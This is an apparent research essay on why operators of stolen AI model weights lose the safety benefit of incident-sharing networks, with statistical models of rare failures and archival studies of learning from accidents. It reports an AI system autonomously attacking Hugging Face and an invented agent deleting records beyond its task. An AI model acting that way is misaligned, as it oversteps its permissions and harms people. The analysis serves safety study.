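# Incident and Near-Miss Sharing Networks and the Operators Who Cannot Join Them

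## What incident sharing is, and who is shut out of it

Incident sharing means that organisations running dangerous technology tell one another about their failures, so that others can correct the same fault before it hurts anyone. American nuclear utilities do this through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Airline crews confidentially report their own mistakes, and the reports reach other airlines without the sender's name. In 2025 several of the largest AI developers agreed to exchange some safety information.

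Operators share incidents because serious accidents are rare. A company can run a reactor or a fleet of aircraft for decades without a disaster, and its engineers then have very little history of their own to show what might cause the first one. Other companies have run similar machines and seen them fail in other ways, so the companies' combined failures are a much better guide.

To take part in incident sharing, a company has to admit that it runs the system involved. Most companies can do this easily, but a group that has stolen an AI model and runs it in secret cannot ask anyone about a fault in the model without revealing the theft. Such a group is a covert operator, meaning one that cannot let others know it runs the system.

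### From a slip to an accident

An invented case helps define the terms. A company runs an AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, to tidy a hospital's files. In January a technician in a hurry gives the agent a password that opens more folders than the job needs. Nothing happens. In March the agent deletes a folder of old staff rotas unrelated to its task, and the hospital restores them from a backup the same afternoon. In June it starts deleting live prescription records. An administrator who has logged in for another reason notices the file count falling and cuts the agent off. On a Sunday night in September the agent deletes prescription records again, but nobody is watching and the backup is out of order. On Monday a patient whose allergy is missing from the record receives the wrong drug and dies.

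The company is the *operator*, the organisation that runs the hazardous system. The September event was an *accident*, an event that causes serious harm. The June event was a *near miss*, one that could have become an accident but did not, in this case through luck. *Incident* is the broadest term. It covers any event in which something went wrong, whether or not serious harm followed, so it includes the events of March, June and September. Public databases of AI incidents define the term differently, which matters a good deal to anyone counting their entries.

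A *precursor* is an earlier event that contains part of the chain of failures leading to a later accident. The careless password was one, although in January hardly anyone would have called it an incident. An event is a near miss because of how it ended, but a precursor because of its relation to something that came later, so people can usually identify precursors with confidence only in hindsight. Much of the value of other operators' experience is that an operator can learn from an accident elsewhere that a seemingly trivial slip it has just made is the start of a known chain.

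*Exposure* is the amount of operation over which failures could have occurred. Nuclear engineers count it in reactor-years, airlines in flights, and an AI operator might count model runs. One death in 40,000 runs suggests a much higher failure rate than one in 40 million. Suppose the fatal kind of deletion happens on average once in 200,000 runs and the company makes 40,000 runs a year. It would wait five years, on average, to see its first case. Ten companies of the same size would together see an average of two a year, and if the first company affected told the others, they could act on its case without having suffered one themselves. *Pooled experience* is the combined failures and exposure of many operators.

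### Sharing and reporting

The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) defines "information sharing" and "incident reporting" separately, though people often use the terms interchangeably. The Forum is an industry association whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. "Frontier" models are the most capable models of their time.

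The Forum defines information sharing as the ongoing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Participants give and receive findings and lessons in anticipation of future problems, without needing a specific event to prompt them. Because sharing is reciprocal, it depends heavily on trust, and it quickly loses value once participants fear that what they share will lead to a regulatory penalty, a lawsuit or a competitive disadvantage.

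Incident reporting means formally notifying a designated authority that a qualifying incident has occurred. The company has a fixed period in which to file, and information generally goes one way, from the company to the authority. Law or regulation usually requires the report, though a company may also report voluntarily.

In the hospital case, the death in September is the sort of event a legislator would make reportable. The near miss in June probably falls below the threshold, and the password certainly does. The Frontier Model Forum holds that near misses and precursors generally belong in voluntary sharing channels. It also warns against mixing the two systems, because a company that becomes subject to reporting duties by joining a sharing group will sensibly limit what it tells the group. The Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting. Its distinction between mandatory reporting and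 voluntary sharing is sound, but a trade association has an interest in narrow reporting duties, so its advice on where to set the threshold deserves some caution.

A company may disclose an incident even when the law does not require it to. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack, as Hiscott and Hendrycks recount in *AISN #78* (2026). California's law did not require OpenAI to report the incident, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, but within a week other developers had learned of a serious failure and whose models were responsible.

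An operator in hiding probably loses more by being shut out of sharing than by not reporting. A report gives information to the authority. An operator that never files one misses the authority's questions, some of which might have been useful, but it can still read whatever the authority later publishes. Through sharing, it would also learn about near misses and odd early signs that seldom reach a public document.

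### How stolen weights make a covert operator

Developers train a large AI model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, step by step, until the model's outputs are good. The finished numbers are the *model weights*. RAND, an American research organisation, describes them in a 2024 report as the learnable parameters that "encode the core capabilities" of the model. They are stored as computer files, and anyone with a copy and enough suitable hardware can run the model.

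Most customers of a leading AI company never have access to its weights. They send requests to servers run by the company or a partner cloud provider, which can log the requests, block dangerous ones and close the account. A thief who has copied the weights runs them on separate machines, so the developer receives none of the requests and cannot see what the copy does. The developer may not notice the theft, because the original files stay in place. A large model needs many expensive chips and a lot of electricity, however, and the people who supply these may become curious about how they are being used.

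A thief also has little commercial reason to offer a stolen model publicly. In the short blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argues that even a state such as Russia could not make money by selling public access, because it lacks the chips and economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices. Banerjee allows an exception for a model that its developer had not yet released. The argument is brief and has no data behind it, but the economics are plausible and suggest that a thief would use the model privately, with few users.

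The theft ends several ordinary contacts, most obviously the supplier's warnings. Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other businesses, suffered two breaches in October 2026. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes what followed for one customer, the software firm Notion. Fireworks told Notion of the incident on 2 November, and Notion disconnected its systems and deleted its data from Fireworks. On 6 November Fireworks told Notion that the intruders might have reached customer data, and Notion opened a further investigation. Fireworks could send these warnings because it knew who its customers were. A developer that discovers a dangerous fault in its model can likewise warn its customers and send them a corrected version. But it has no way to contact the thief, whose copy keeps the fault until the thief finds it or reads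 about it.

Covert operators also have a harder time finding outside examiners. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI (2026) worked with the security firm CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the models had done, and with two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, on an independent assessment of the models' behaviour. Anthropic has gone further and begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's, its chief executive reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). A covert operator could in principle hire its own experts, but each one would be another person who knows the secret.

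The operator of a stolen model is also likely to hear fewer complaints from users. A public product has many users who have no obligation to the company and will post about anything strange it does. A stolen model's users are likely to be the thief's own staff, who are few and have good reason to keep quiet. Outsiders who are harmed can still speak up, as Hugging Face did, and a covert operator could read such an announcement but could not reply to it. OpenAI and Hugging Face worked together on the July attack, so each could compare its evidence with the other's. A thief whose agent had broken into the same platform would have only its own half of the evidence.

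Sharing networks depend on the last of these contacts, fellow operators. An engineer who sees a model behave oddly can ask a counterpart at another developer whether they have seen the same thing, but a covert operator has no peer it can safely ask.

### What is publicly known about stolen weights

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly documented a case in which someone stole a frontier model's weights and ran them in secret. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. News coverage from the following year describes related incidents but no such case.

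The closest case is the early October breach at Fireworks. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that it reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, says the incomplete models were model weights. These weights were unfinished and belonged to customers of a hosting company. Neither account names a frontier developer among the owners or describes anyone running the copies.

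Other thefts in the news concern something other than weights:

- **Distillation.** In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, warned that Chinese companies were extracting the abilities of American models on a large scale. There were six such companies, and their targets included Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). In distillation, as Townsend explains in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), the attacker captures a model's outputs and uses them to train a different model. The result is a new system with failings of its own, and its maker can offer it openly.
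- **Hijacked access.** Criminals steal a company's login credentials for a hosted model and resell the use of it, a trade that security researchers call LLMjacking. Greig cites cases in which the victim's bill passed $100,000 in a day. The weights stay where they were, and the host can cut off the intruder.
- **Trade secrets.** US prosecutors charged a Chinese national living in California with stealing AI trade secrets from Google, his employer, a case that the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) cites as an example of the danger from insiders. Its account of the charge does not mention weights.

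The absence of a documented case tells us little. A victim that never detects a theft cannot announce it, and one that does may prefer to say nothing. Even a victim that is looking can miss a theft for a while. 林 notes that when Fireworks first notified customers in October, it had detected no unauthorised access to their models or datasets. It corrected this about a month later. Developers do regard the danger as real. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says Anthropic delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks, primarily to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. He adds that the decision was not prompted by an incident or by any credible concern about one. The delay is evidence that developers worry about theft, but as far as the public can tell, the covert operator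 of a frontier model is still hypothetical.

### The question, and why the evidence is indirect

An operator that must hide what it runs, such as one using a stolen model, loses the safety knowledge that other operators or outsiders would have shared had they known whom to tell. It can still read published papers and test its own copy. It may also lack good engineers, money, or concern for safety, but it would have those problems even if it operated openly. The lost knowledge matters to people far from the operator too, because an accident with a stolen model might affect more than the thief's computers.

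Direct evidence is scarce, and more diligent research could not easily change that. Covert operators publish no accident records, and the known ones are those that failed to stay hidden, which makes them a poor sample of the rest. The case therefore has to rest on other kinds of evidence. Statistical theory sets limits on what anyone can infer from one short record. Archival studies and experiments test whether organisations learn from the failures of others, which cannot be assumed. Records from the nuclear, aviation and AI networks show what their members exchange and, in places, what changed as a result. Histories of operators that were cut off from their industry come closest to the covert case, but there are few of them, and isolation was seldom the only problem.

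## Statistical theory: what one operator can infer from its own record

An operator learns very little about how safe it is from five years without an accident. The same statistical limit applies to open and covert operators, but an open operator can add other companies' records to its own.

### Five years without an accident

If accidents happen at a constant average rate r, and one accident makes the next neither more nor less likely, the chance of having none during exposure t is e^(-rt), where e is about 2.718. Dividing t into n short slices gives each slice a chance of about rt/n of containing an accident. The chance that all n slices pass without one is therefore about (1 − rt/n)^n, which approaches e^(-rt) as the slices get shorter. This is the Poisson model, which statisticians use widely for counts of rare events.

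If a technology causes one accident per 200 operator-years, r is 0.005 a year. A lone operator running for five years should expect 0.025 accidents, and the chance that it will have none of its own to study is e^(-0.025), or 97.5%. It would have to run for about 139 years to have an even chance of at least one.

The clean record is also weak evidence that the rate is low. After zero accidents, statisticians usually take the highest plausible rate to be the one at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance. Setting e^(-rt) equal to 0.05 gives rt = 3.0, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/t. After five years the bound is 0.6 accidents a year. The operator's record is therefore compatible with an average of one accident every 20 months, although the true rate is 120 times lower. The bound would fall to the true rate only after 600 clean years.

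If 60 such operators pool their records from the same five years, they have 300 operator-years between them and should expect 1.5 accidents. The chance that at least one of them has an accident is about 78%. If none does, the upper bound on the accident rate is 3/300, or 0.01 per operator-year.

The difference is clearest when engineers are deciding between two possible rates, such as 0.005 a year and 0.05 a year. Five clean years at one operator have a 97.5% chance at the lower rate and a 78% chance at the higher one, so that record hardly helps them decide. Five clean years across the whole pool have a 22% chance at the lower rate and about three chances in ten million at the higher one, so a clean pooled record can rule out the higher rate.

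After one accident, operators in a pool can still estimate the rate only roughly. One accident in 300 operator-years is compatible with a rate anywhere from one per 54 operator-years to one per 12,000. The details of the accident are more useful than the rate estimate, because the other 59 operators can check their own systems for the same sequence of failures.

As an industry gets safer, each operator has fewer accidents of its own to learn from. *The Safety Paradox* (Searle, 2026), by the safety director of IATA, the airlines' trade association, reports that airlines had one accident for every 268,703 flights in 2005 and one for every 760,000 in 2025. At those rates, an airline making 100,000 flights a year would have waited, on average, under three years for an accident in 2005 and more than seven in 2025. The Flight Safety Foundation's *The Need for Learning From All Operations* (2022)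 describes the industry as "becoming victims of our success" and recommends, among other remedies, pooling data from many operators and regions.

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"* reports that all three major nuclear power accidents had precursors in earlier incidents, often at a different site or in a different country. This gives some support to looking beyond one's own site, because the operators' own records would often have lacked the warning. But analysts found these precursors by working backwards from the accidents, so these cases don't show how many similar incidents led to nothing.

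### Adding near misses

Near misses are more common than accidents and do much less harm. By one definition in the National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004), a near miss would have become an accident if one more event had happened. If that last event happens about one time in 30, an industry will have roughly 30 near misses per accident. In the running example, each operator would then average 0.15 near misses a year.

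| Over five years | Lone operator | Pool of 60 operators |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 5 operator-years | 300 operator-years |
| Expected accidents | 0.025 | 1.5 |
| Chance of at least one accident | 2.5% | 78% |
| Upper bound on accident rate if there are none | 0.6 a year | 0.01 a year |
| Expected near misses | 0.75 | 45 |
| Chance of at least one near miss | 53% | almost 100% |

The lone operator now has a better than even chance of seeing an event it can study. If it sees no near miss in five years, it can put the near-miss rate below 0.6 a year and, dividing by 30, the accident rate below 0.02. That bound is 30 times tighter than the one it had from accidents alone. A pool with 45 near misses can narrow the accident rate to between one per 270 and one per 150 operator-years.

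Both calculations assume that the ratio is 30. Measuring the ratio requires accident data, and the lone operator has had no accidents, so it has to take the figure from someone else. If the true ratio is three, the lone operator's bound rises from 0.02 to 0.2 a year. Even the pool, with one or two accidents, can estimate the ratio only roughly.

Estimating accident risk from near misses also requires assuming that the two come about in the same way. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, notes that nuclear and chemical engineers have long assumed that only chance separates them. If that is true, near misses are a representative sample of events that could have become accidents. But a low near-miss count does not show that the risk of an accident is low if some accidents arise by a route that produces no near misses.

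People can also misread a near miss. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) points out that people can take it as proof of success or as evidence of a weakness. In the invented hospital case, the company might have concluded in June that its safeguards worked, since an administrator stopped the agent in time, or that only an unplanned login saved the prescription records. Organisations also struggle to pick the important precursors out of many trivial signals, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Flirting with Disaster*. How well they do this in practice is a question for archival studies and experiments.

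### How much others' experience should count

So far we have assumed that every operator in the pool has the same accident rate. Real operators differ in equipment, staff and care, so an accident at one is imperfect evidence about another. We can use the gamma-Poisson model to calculate how much weight to give that evidence.

In this model each operator has its own rate, and the rates across the industry follow a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve with many low values and a tail of high ones. Two numbers, a and b, fix its form. The average rate is a/b, and the standard deviation is the average divided by the square root of a, so a small a means that operators differ a lot. An operator with no record starts from the industry average. After x accidents in t years, its best estimate of its own rate (the "posterior mean") is

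(a + x)/(b + t).

The formula treats the industry's experience as if the operator had already had *a* accidents in *b* years. The operator's own record gets a weight of *t*/(*b* + *t*), and the industry average gets the rest.

Two hypothetical industries both average 0.005 accidents per operator per year. Operators in the first are fairly alike (a = 4, b = 800), with a standard deviation half the average. Operators in the second differ widely (a = 0.25, b = 50), with a standard deviation twice the average. Five years without an accident lower an operator's estimated rate to 0.00497 in the first industry and 0.0045 in the second. One accident in those five years raises it to 0.0062 in the first and 0.023 in the second.

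An operator in the varied industry should therefore take its own accident very seriously, as a sign that it may be one of the less safe operators. But its five-year record still gets only 9% of the weight in estimating its risk. Other operators' experience is less useful when operators differ, but one short record is a poor substitute for it.

Someone also has to measure how much operators in the industry differ, which takes data from many of them. In the running example, the pool's 60 members have had about 45 near misses. About 30 members will have had none if they are all fairly alike, compared with about 42 if they differ widely and a minority accounts for nearly all the cases. A lone operator has only its own count, so it cannot tell how much the operators in its industry differ.

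A pool can mislead an operator that differs from the others more than it realises. Suppose an operator's true accident rate is 0.05, ten times the average, because it lacks safeguards that the rest have. If it assumes that operators are fairly alike, it would typically take about 640 years of its own accident record to raise its estimate to half the true rate, compared with about 40 years if it assumes that they differ widely. A covert operator has good reason to think itself unusual, since it runs the system without its supplier's warnings and probably with few staff, so it should treat an industry average as an underestimate of its own rate.

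Incident counts can also mislead without exposure data. The Flight Safety Foundation gives an example with two air traffic control sectors, Blue and Red. In Blue, 70% of incidents happen while aircraft are climbing or descending, which is in proportion to the 70% of flight time they spend doing so. In Red, the share of incidents is 50%, but aircraft spend only 10% of their flight time climbing or descending. Workshop audiences usually conclude from the incident percentages alone that Blue has the bigger problem with climbs and descents. Someone who reads only a list of another operator's failures also lacks exposure data and can make the same mistake.

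Pooling can also hide a local fault. Tamuz observes that analysts who have confidential reports from American crews across the country can recognise a pattern in events that a single airline might have dismissed as isolated. But they cannot find a fault peculiar to one airline, because the reports no longer carry the airline's name. British Airways got both benefits by building a reporting system for its own use. Other airlines later adopted the same design, which let the airlines pool their data as well. An operator does best with both its own records and pooled ones, but a covert operator has only its own.

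### Learning from samples of one or fewer

Everything above only counts accidents, but an investigator can learn much more from an accident than the fact that it happened. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) asked how organisations learn when "history is not generous with experience". They discuss two strategies: experiencing the few events more richly, and simulating events that did not happen. They judge both by reliability, roughly whether people in the organisation come to agree on an interpretation, and by validity, whether the interpretation is correct. An organisation can have either without the other, as when everyone agrees on the wrong cause.

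An organisation experiences an event more richly by studying it as a detailed story. The Flight Safety Foundation, which adapts the idea to aviation, suggests asking people with different expertise and cultural backgrounds to interpret the same event, and breaking the event into many smaller ones. After the September death, the hospital's investigators would talk to the pharmacist, the night staff, the technician who gave out the password and the engineers who built the agent. They would divide the accident into the overbroad password, the deletion, the unwatched Sunday night, the broken backup and the missing allergy. The death has happened once, but backups fail fairly often and nights without staff occur every week, so the company can gather a reasonable sample of each part.

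The weakness is that one event has many possible causes, and the operator has no other case to compare it with. It cannot tell, for example, whether it mattered that the event happened on a Sunday. Tamuz, who co-wrote the 1991 paper, later wrote that investigators may be unable to tell whether the conditions before an accident were precursors or a coincidence, and that a struggle over blame may obscure what contributed to it. A covert operator also has fewer people to consult, though consulting more would add interpretations without adding a second case to decide between them.

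To simulate events that did not happen, an organisation treats the actual event as one draw from a range of possible events and tries to work out the others. In the running example, suppose an agent starts deleting live records 0.15 times a year, nobody is watching one time in five, and the backup is out of order one time in six. If the two safeguards fail independently, a lone operator that has never had an accident can still calculate the correct rate of unrecoverable deletions, which is 0.15 × 1/5 × 1/6, or 0.005 a year.

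But suppose that technicians always take the backup offline for maintenance on nights when nobody is watching. The backup is then out of order only when the agent is unwatched, and the rate is 0.15 × 1/6, or 0.025 a year. That is five times higher, even though each safeguard fails exactly as often as before. The operator would have to think of the connection itself, whereas another operator that had suffered the combination could describe it. Simulations are most likely to be wrong about combinations that nobody has imagined, which are also the ones an operator most needs to hear about from somebody else.

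March and colleagues warned that neither strategy guarantees agreement, valid knowledge, better performance or even the organisation's survival. Their paper is an analysis illustrated with cases, so it shows what organisations can try but not how often it works.

*Experiencing the Improbable* (Lampel, Shamsie and Shapira, 2009) later made the two ways of thinking explicit. Rare events can be viewed as probability estimates, usually calculated from frequency, or as opportunities for "unique sensemaking", in which people work out what a particular event means. An isolated operator would struggle to estimate probabilities from its own accidents. It can still make sense of a single event, but it has few ways to test its explanation.

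*Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events* (Starbuck, 2009) is more pessimistic about how people interpret rare events. They tend to blame peculiar circumstances or outside interference, and uncertainty encourages wishful thinking and reliance on existing beliefs. People who think they have nothing to learn are unlikely to learn anything, though Starbuck holds that deliberate effort can bring large benefits. This pessimism fits the gamma-Poisson calculation, in which five years of one operator's data hardly change the starting estimate. An operator that starts with an unfounded belief that its system is safe will need a long time to correct it from its own record.

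Experience can also mislead just after a rare loss. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* discusses a model in which people choose whatever worked best in the most similar past situations, and judge similarity partly by the latest run of outcomes. Few past situations resemble the one just after a rare loss, so in the worked example people at that point draw on fewer than five experiences and tend to give the rare loss too little weight. The model concerns individuals making repeated choices in a laboratory and may not describe a company with an investigation team.

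### When an operator has millions of runs

The strongest objection to applying any of this to AI is that an AI operator can collect a far larger sample than an airline can. An airline cannot fly a century's worth of flights in a month, but an AI operator can run thousands of copies of an agent at once and collect millions of runs in weeks. At a million runs a week, the company in the hospital case would see the fatal kind of deletion five times a week instead of once in five years. Three million runs without a failure would put the upper bound on the failure rate at one in a million.

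The objection is correct for some failures. If a model garbles a file name once in 200,000 attempts regardless of the setting, a lone operator with millions of runs will discover the fault quickly without a network. The example of one failure per 200 operator-years does not apply to such faults.

In the formula, however, t counts only runs in which the failure could have happened. Three million runs spent summarising documents give a t of zero for the deletion of live records, because the agent had no permission to delete anything. The bound is then 3/0, which is undefined. Many serious failures can likewise happen only in certain settings or with certain tools, and an operator encounters new settings much more slowly than it accumulates runs.

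Suppose a model has a fault that appears in one of every 50 hospital records systems. An operator that works with four systems has a 92% chance of never encountering it, and running the agent a million times in each system does not change that. Sixty such operators with no systems in common would have less than a 1% chance of all missing it. *Putting the individual in the context of the organization* makes a similar point about randomised trials, which also take place in a particular context and whose results may not carry over to another.

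Calendar time also limits the sample. A million runs in three weeks include only three Sunday nights, no year-end and no change of staff. If people become careless about checking an agent after a year of good results, an operator can't observe that sooner by running more copies in parallel.

Users add variety that an operator cannot easily produce alone. A public product is used by people who are confused, unwell or malicious, and who write in ways its makers did not expect. A covert operator's staff may send its system as many requests, but those requests come from a few people with similar aims.

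This statistical model fails for attacks, because attackers do not choose inputs at random. An input that makes an agent hand over its passwords might turn up once in ten billion ordinary runs, but an attacker who has found it can use it every time. The rate of such failures depends on who is looking for these inputs and what they know, so an operator learns little about it from millions of ordinary runs and would learn more from one warning by another operator that had been attacked.

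An operator can count only the failures it notices. If it notices a fraction d of the failures that occur, a record with no known failures gives an upper bound of 3/(dt) on the failure rate. A program crash is easy to notice, but it takes a competent reader to notice a plausible but wrong dose in a patient's file. If staff read one in a thousand of three million runs, they check only 3,000 for such errors, and finding none gives an upper bound of one in a thousand.

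*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2019) proves that no method can estimate the total probability of outcomes not yet seen in a sample, called the missing mass, with reliable relative accuracy for every possible distribution. An operator with a large sample can establish that the unseen outcomes are rare as a group, but not whether their total probability is one in a million or one in a billion, unless it assumes something about how quickly probabilities fall from common outcomes to rare ones. Methods for forecasting rare behaviour from tests make such assumptions. The theorem also applies to a pool of operators' records, whose only advantage is that it already contains more kinds of outcome.

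A lone AI operator can learn a lot about faults that recur in the conditions it already works in, but its sample stays small when each setting, season, kind of user or attack counts as one observation.

### Why identical weights matter

A thief running a stolen model has an advantage that few operators of other machines have had, because every copy of a model's weights contains the same numbers. Given the same input and settings, all copies have the same chance of producing each possible output, apart from small differences in how hardware rounds its calculations. Two reactors of the same design, by contrast, differ in their pumps, welds and crews.

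If the developer finds that a certain kind of request makes its model delete files, the thief's copy has the same fault. In the gamma-Poisson model, identical operators can count one another's exposure in full, and the thief and the developer are identical with respect to faults in the weights. Suppose the developer has made three billion suitable runs without a certain failure, and the thief three million. The thief's own record gives an upper bound of one in a million on the failure rate, and the developer's gives one in a billion. The thief could learn as much from another operator's record only if that operator also ran the same weights.

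The rest of the system may be different. A developer usually surrounds its model with instructions, filters and monitoring, and a thief who copies only the weights has none of these. If the model issues a destructive command once in 10,000 runs and the developer's filters stop 99 of every 100 such commands, the developer has one harmful event per million runs, while the thief has one per 10,000. A thief who relied on the developer's accident rate would underestimate its own by a factor of 100.

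The developer's count of blocked commands would give the thief a much better estimate, because each of the developer's near misses would have been an accident for the thief. But the thief is unlikely to see that count, since near misses rarely appear in public documents.

The copies also become less alike over time. When the developer retrains its model, its later experience is with different weights, although some faults may survive the change. If the thief also trains its copy, the two models diverge further, and a failure in one becomes ordinary, uncertain evidence about the other.

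## Archival studies and experiments: do organisations learn from others' failures and from near misses?

An operator that hears of a failure elsewhere may not act on it, although the calculations so far assume that it will. In 1995 British Airways recommended changes to the Concorde's water deflector. Air France also flew the Concorde but did not make the changes, as investigators discovered after one of its Concordes crashed in 2000. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) use the case in *Learning from Complexity* to show how unevenly airlines learn.

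If operators usually ignored one another's failures, a covert operator would lose little by being shut out of a sharing network. Researchers have tested this mainly with archival studies, which use old accident records to see whether organisations improved after their own failures or after other organisations' failures. These studies moderately support the claim that organisations improve after others' accidents. They also suggest that organisations learn from near misses only when the danger is obvious. Some of the evidence that organisations learn from their own failures may be a statistical artefact, although it long looked just as strong as the evidence on others' accidents.

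### Learning from one's own failures

Rocket launches suit this research because they fail fairly often and nobody disputes the result. In 2010 Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai published an analysis of more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 (about 9%) failed. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, they found that organisations with past failures were less likely to fail later than those with none on record.

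Madsen and Desai also estimated that, after a year, organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from failures but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. If those rates held steady, about 56% of the knowledge from a failure would remain after five years, and less than 1% of the knowledge from a success. They inferred these percentages from how quickly past launches became less useful for predicting new ones, and did not measure knowledge directly.

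Haunschild and Sullivan collected 1,346 accidents and incidents at 310 US airlines from 1983 to 1997. They compared each airline's yearly rate of events per 100,000 departures with the number of events it had had in the previous three years, giving recent ones more weight. Airlines that had had more events in those three years went on to have lower rates, but the effect was small. One additional recent event was associated with about 0.04 fewer events per 100,000 departures, when the average was about four.

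The variety of causes mattered more. Haunschild and Sullivan sorted the causes into 23 categories and scored each airline on how widely the causes of its events were spread across them. An airline one standard deviation higher in variety had 1.66 fewer events per 100,000 departures. They think varied failures push an airline to look for a deeper cause instead of blaming the pilot. One executive told them about two accidents at the same airline within a year. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing the plane. In the other, mechanics forgot to replace covers on the engines, and both engines lost oil in flight. The accidents seemed unrelated until the airline realised that both the pilot and the mechanics had been hurrying because its culture emphasised on-time departures.

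An airline needs several failures before their causes can vary, so variety partly reflects the number of events. The two measures had a correlation of 0.82, which makes their effects hard to separate. In 929 of the 2,710 yearly observations, the airline had had no accident or incident in the previous three years. Haunschild and Sullivan had to leave those observations out of the main analysis and adjust statistically for the omission. A lone operator with a short record will often have no recent failures to compare either, so it can get variety only from other operators' failures.

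### Learning from others' failures

There is a hint in the same airline data that some airlines learned from others' experience. Generalist airlines, which flew many types of aircraft, had fewer accidents and incidents as the total miles flown by all airlines grew, while specialists, which flew few types, did not. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that generalists have better access to industry information and are more likely to have a department that analyses it.

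This is weak evidence about incident sharing because it relies on miles flown rather than accidents. Total miles rise every year, along with aircraft quality and regulation, as Haunschild and Sullivan acknowledge. But if they are right about why generalists gain more, a network mainly benefits large organisations with staff to analyse what it sends them. A covert operator is probably small and running one model, so it might not have gained much even as a member.

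Railroads provide more direct evidence. *Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes* (Dahlin and Baum, 2007) analysed the accident costs of the largest US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. When a railroad's accident rate moved away from its aspiration level, roughly the rate it regarded as normal for itself, it benefited less from its own experience and more from that of other railroads. Their explanation is that a company performing about as expected makes small adjustments to what it already does, while one that is not searches more widely. Others' experience would then be most useful to an operator that has noticed its accident rate is not normal. A covert operator would have trouble noticing this, since it has no peers' accident rates to compare with its own.

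Dahlin and Baum (2025) returned to these railroads in a book chapter, *My Accident or Yours*, and found that railroads learned more from other railroads' accidents than from their own. A railroad could copy what another had done after an accident, adopt the recommendations of an outside agency that had investigated it, or respond to new regulation based on the pattern of accidents across the industry. Railroads learned from others through the agencies' recommendations and the regulations, and the recommendations were more useful to them than the agencies' analyses of what had gone wrong.

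This is partly good news for a covert operator, which can read published recommendations as easily as anyone. If railroads learned little by talking to one another, it also loses less by having nobody to talk to. But someone has to investigate before a recommendation can be published, and the investigators of a rail accident could question the company involved.

*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) is the best test of whether airlines learn from each other's failures. It uses US data from 1990 to 2007 and fixed-effects Poisson regression, which compares each airline with itself at different times, so permanent differences between airlines, such as a route network with bad weather, cannot explain the result. In these data, airlines improved after their own accidents and after other airlines' accidents.

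Research on individuals fits this only in part. Lapré and Cravey (2022), in *When Success Is Rare and Competitive*, describe earlier work on heart surgeons, who did better after failures by colleagues in the same hospital and worse after their own. The proposed reason is that surgeons credit themselves for their successes and blame outside factors for their failures. Lapré and Cravey then analysed 21,487 observations, each of one driver in one Formula One race, from 1950 to 2017. Drivers did not improve after accidents and collisions they were responsible for, but they did after their own car broke down, which raised their probability of winning the next race by 1.9%, and after a teammate won, which raised it by 1.8%.

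Formula One teammates drive identical cars, so one driver's settings work for the other. At the 1986 Austrian Grand Prix, Alain Prost disliked the experimental settings on his McLaren during the warm-up. The team changed them to settings close to those of his teammate, Keke Rosberg, and Prost won. A thief and a developer running the same model weights are in a similar technical position. But teammates share settings because both drivers' points count towards the team's championship, and a developer has no comparable reason to help a thief.

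### Apparent learning in random data

*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (Bennett and Snyder, 2017) showed that a common method in this field can produce evidence of learning where none has occurred. The paper set out to explain why statistical studies usually found that organisations learned from failure, while researchers who observed organisations directly usually found that they did not. For example, researchers who observed nurses at work concluded that hospitals were not learning from the problems their staff met every day.

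Most of the statistical studies used some version of this equation:

chance of failure = α + β₁ × (past successes) + β₂ × (past failures)

Both counts cover the organisation's whole history up to that point. If β₂ is negative, each additional past failure is associated with a lower chance of failing again, which researchers interpret as learning.

Bennett and Snyder applied the equation to simulated data: 1,000 attempts, each with the same 1% chance of failure, so there was no learning to find. In one such simulation, which happened to contain six failures, each past failure seemed to cut the chance of another by 3.1 percentage points. This result was statistically significant but impossible, since the chance was only 1% to begin with.

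A simpler invented case makes the cause easier to see. Suppose a machine fails on every fifth attempt and never improves. We can group its attempts by the number of failures already on record:

- **Attempts 1 to 5.** There are no past failures. Past successes climb from 0 to 4, and the machine fails on the last attempt, when they are highest.
- **Attempts 6 to 10.** There is one past failure. Past successes climb from 4 to 8, and again the machine fails on the last attempt.

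Every later group looks the same. Each group has to end with a failure, because a failure moves the next attempt into a new group. Within each group, a higher number of past successes is therefore associated with failure, which makes β₁ positive (0.2 for this machine).

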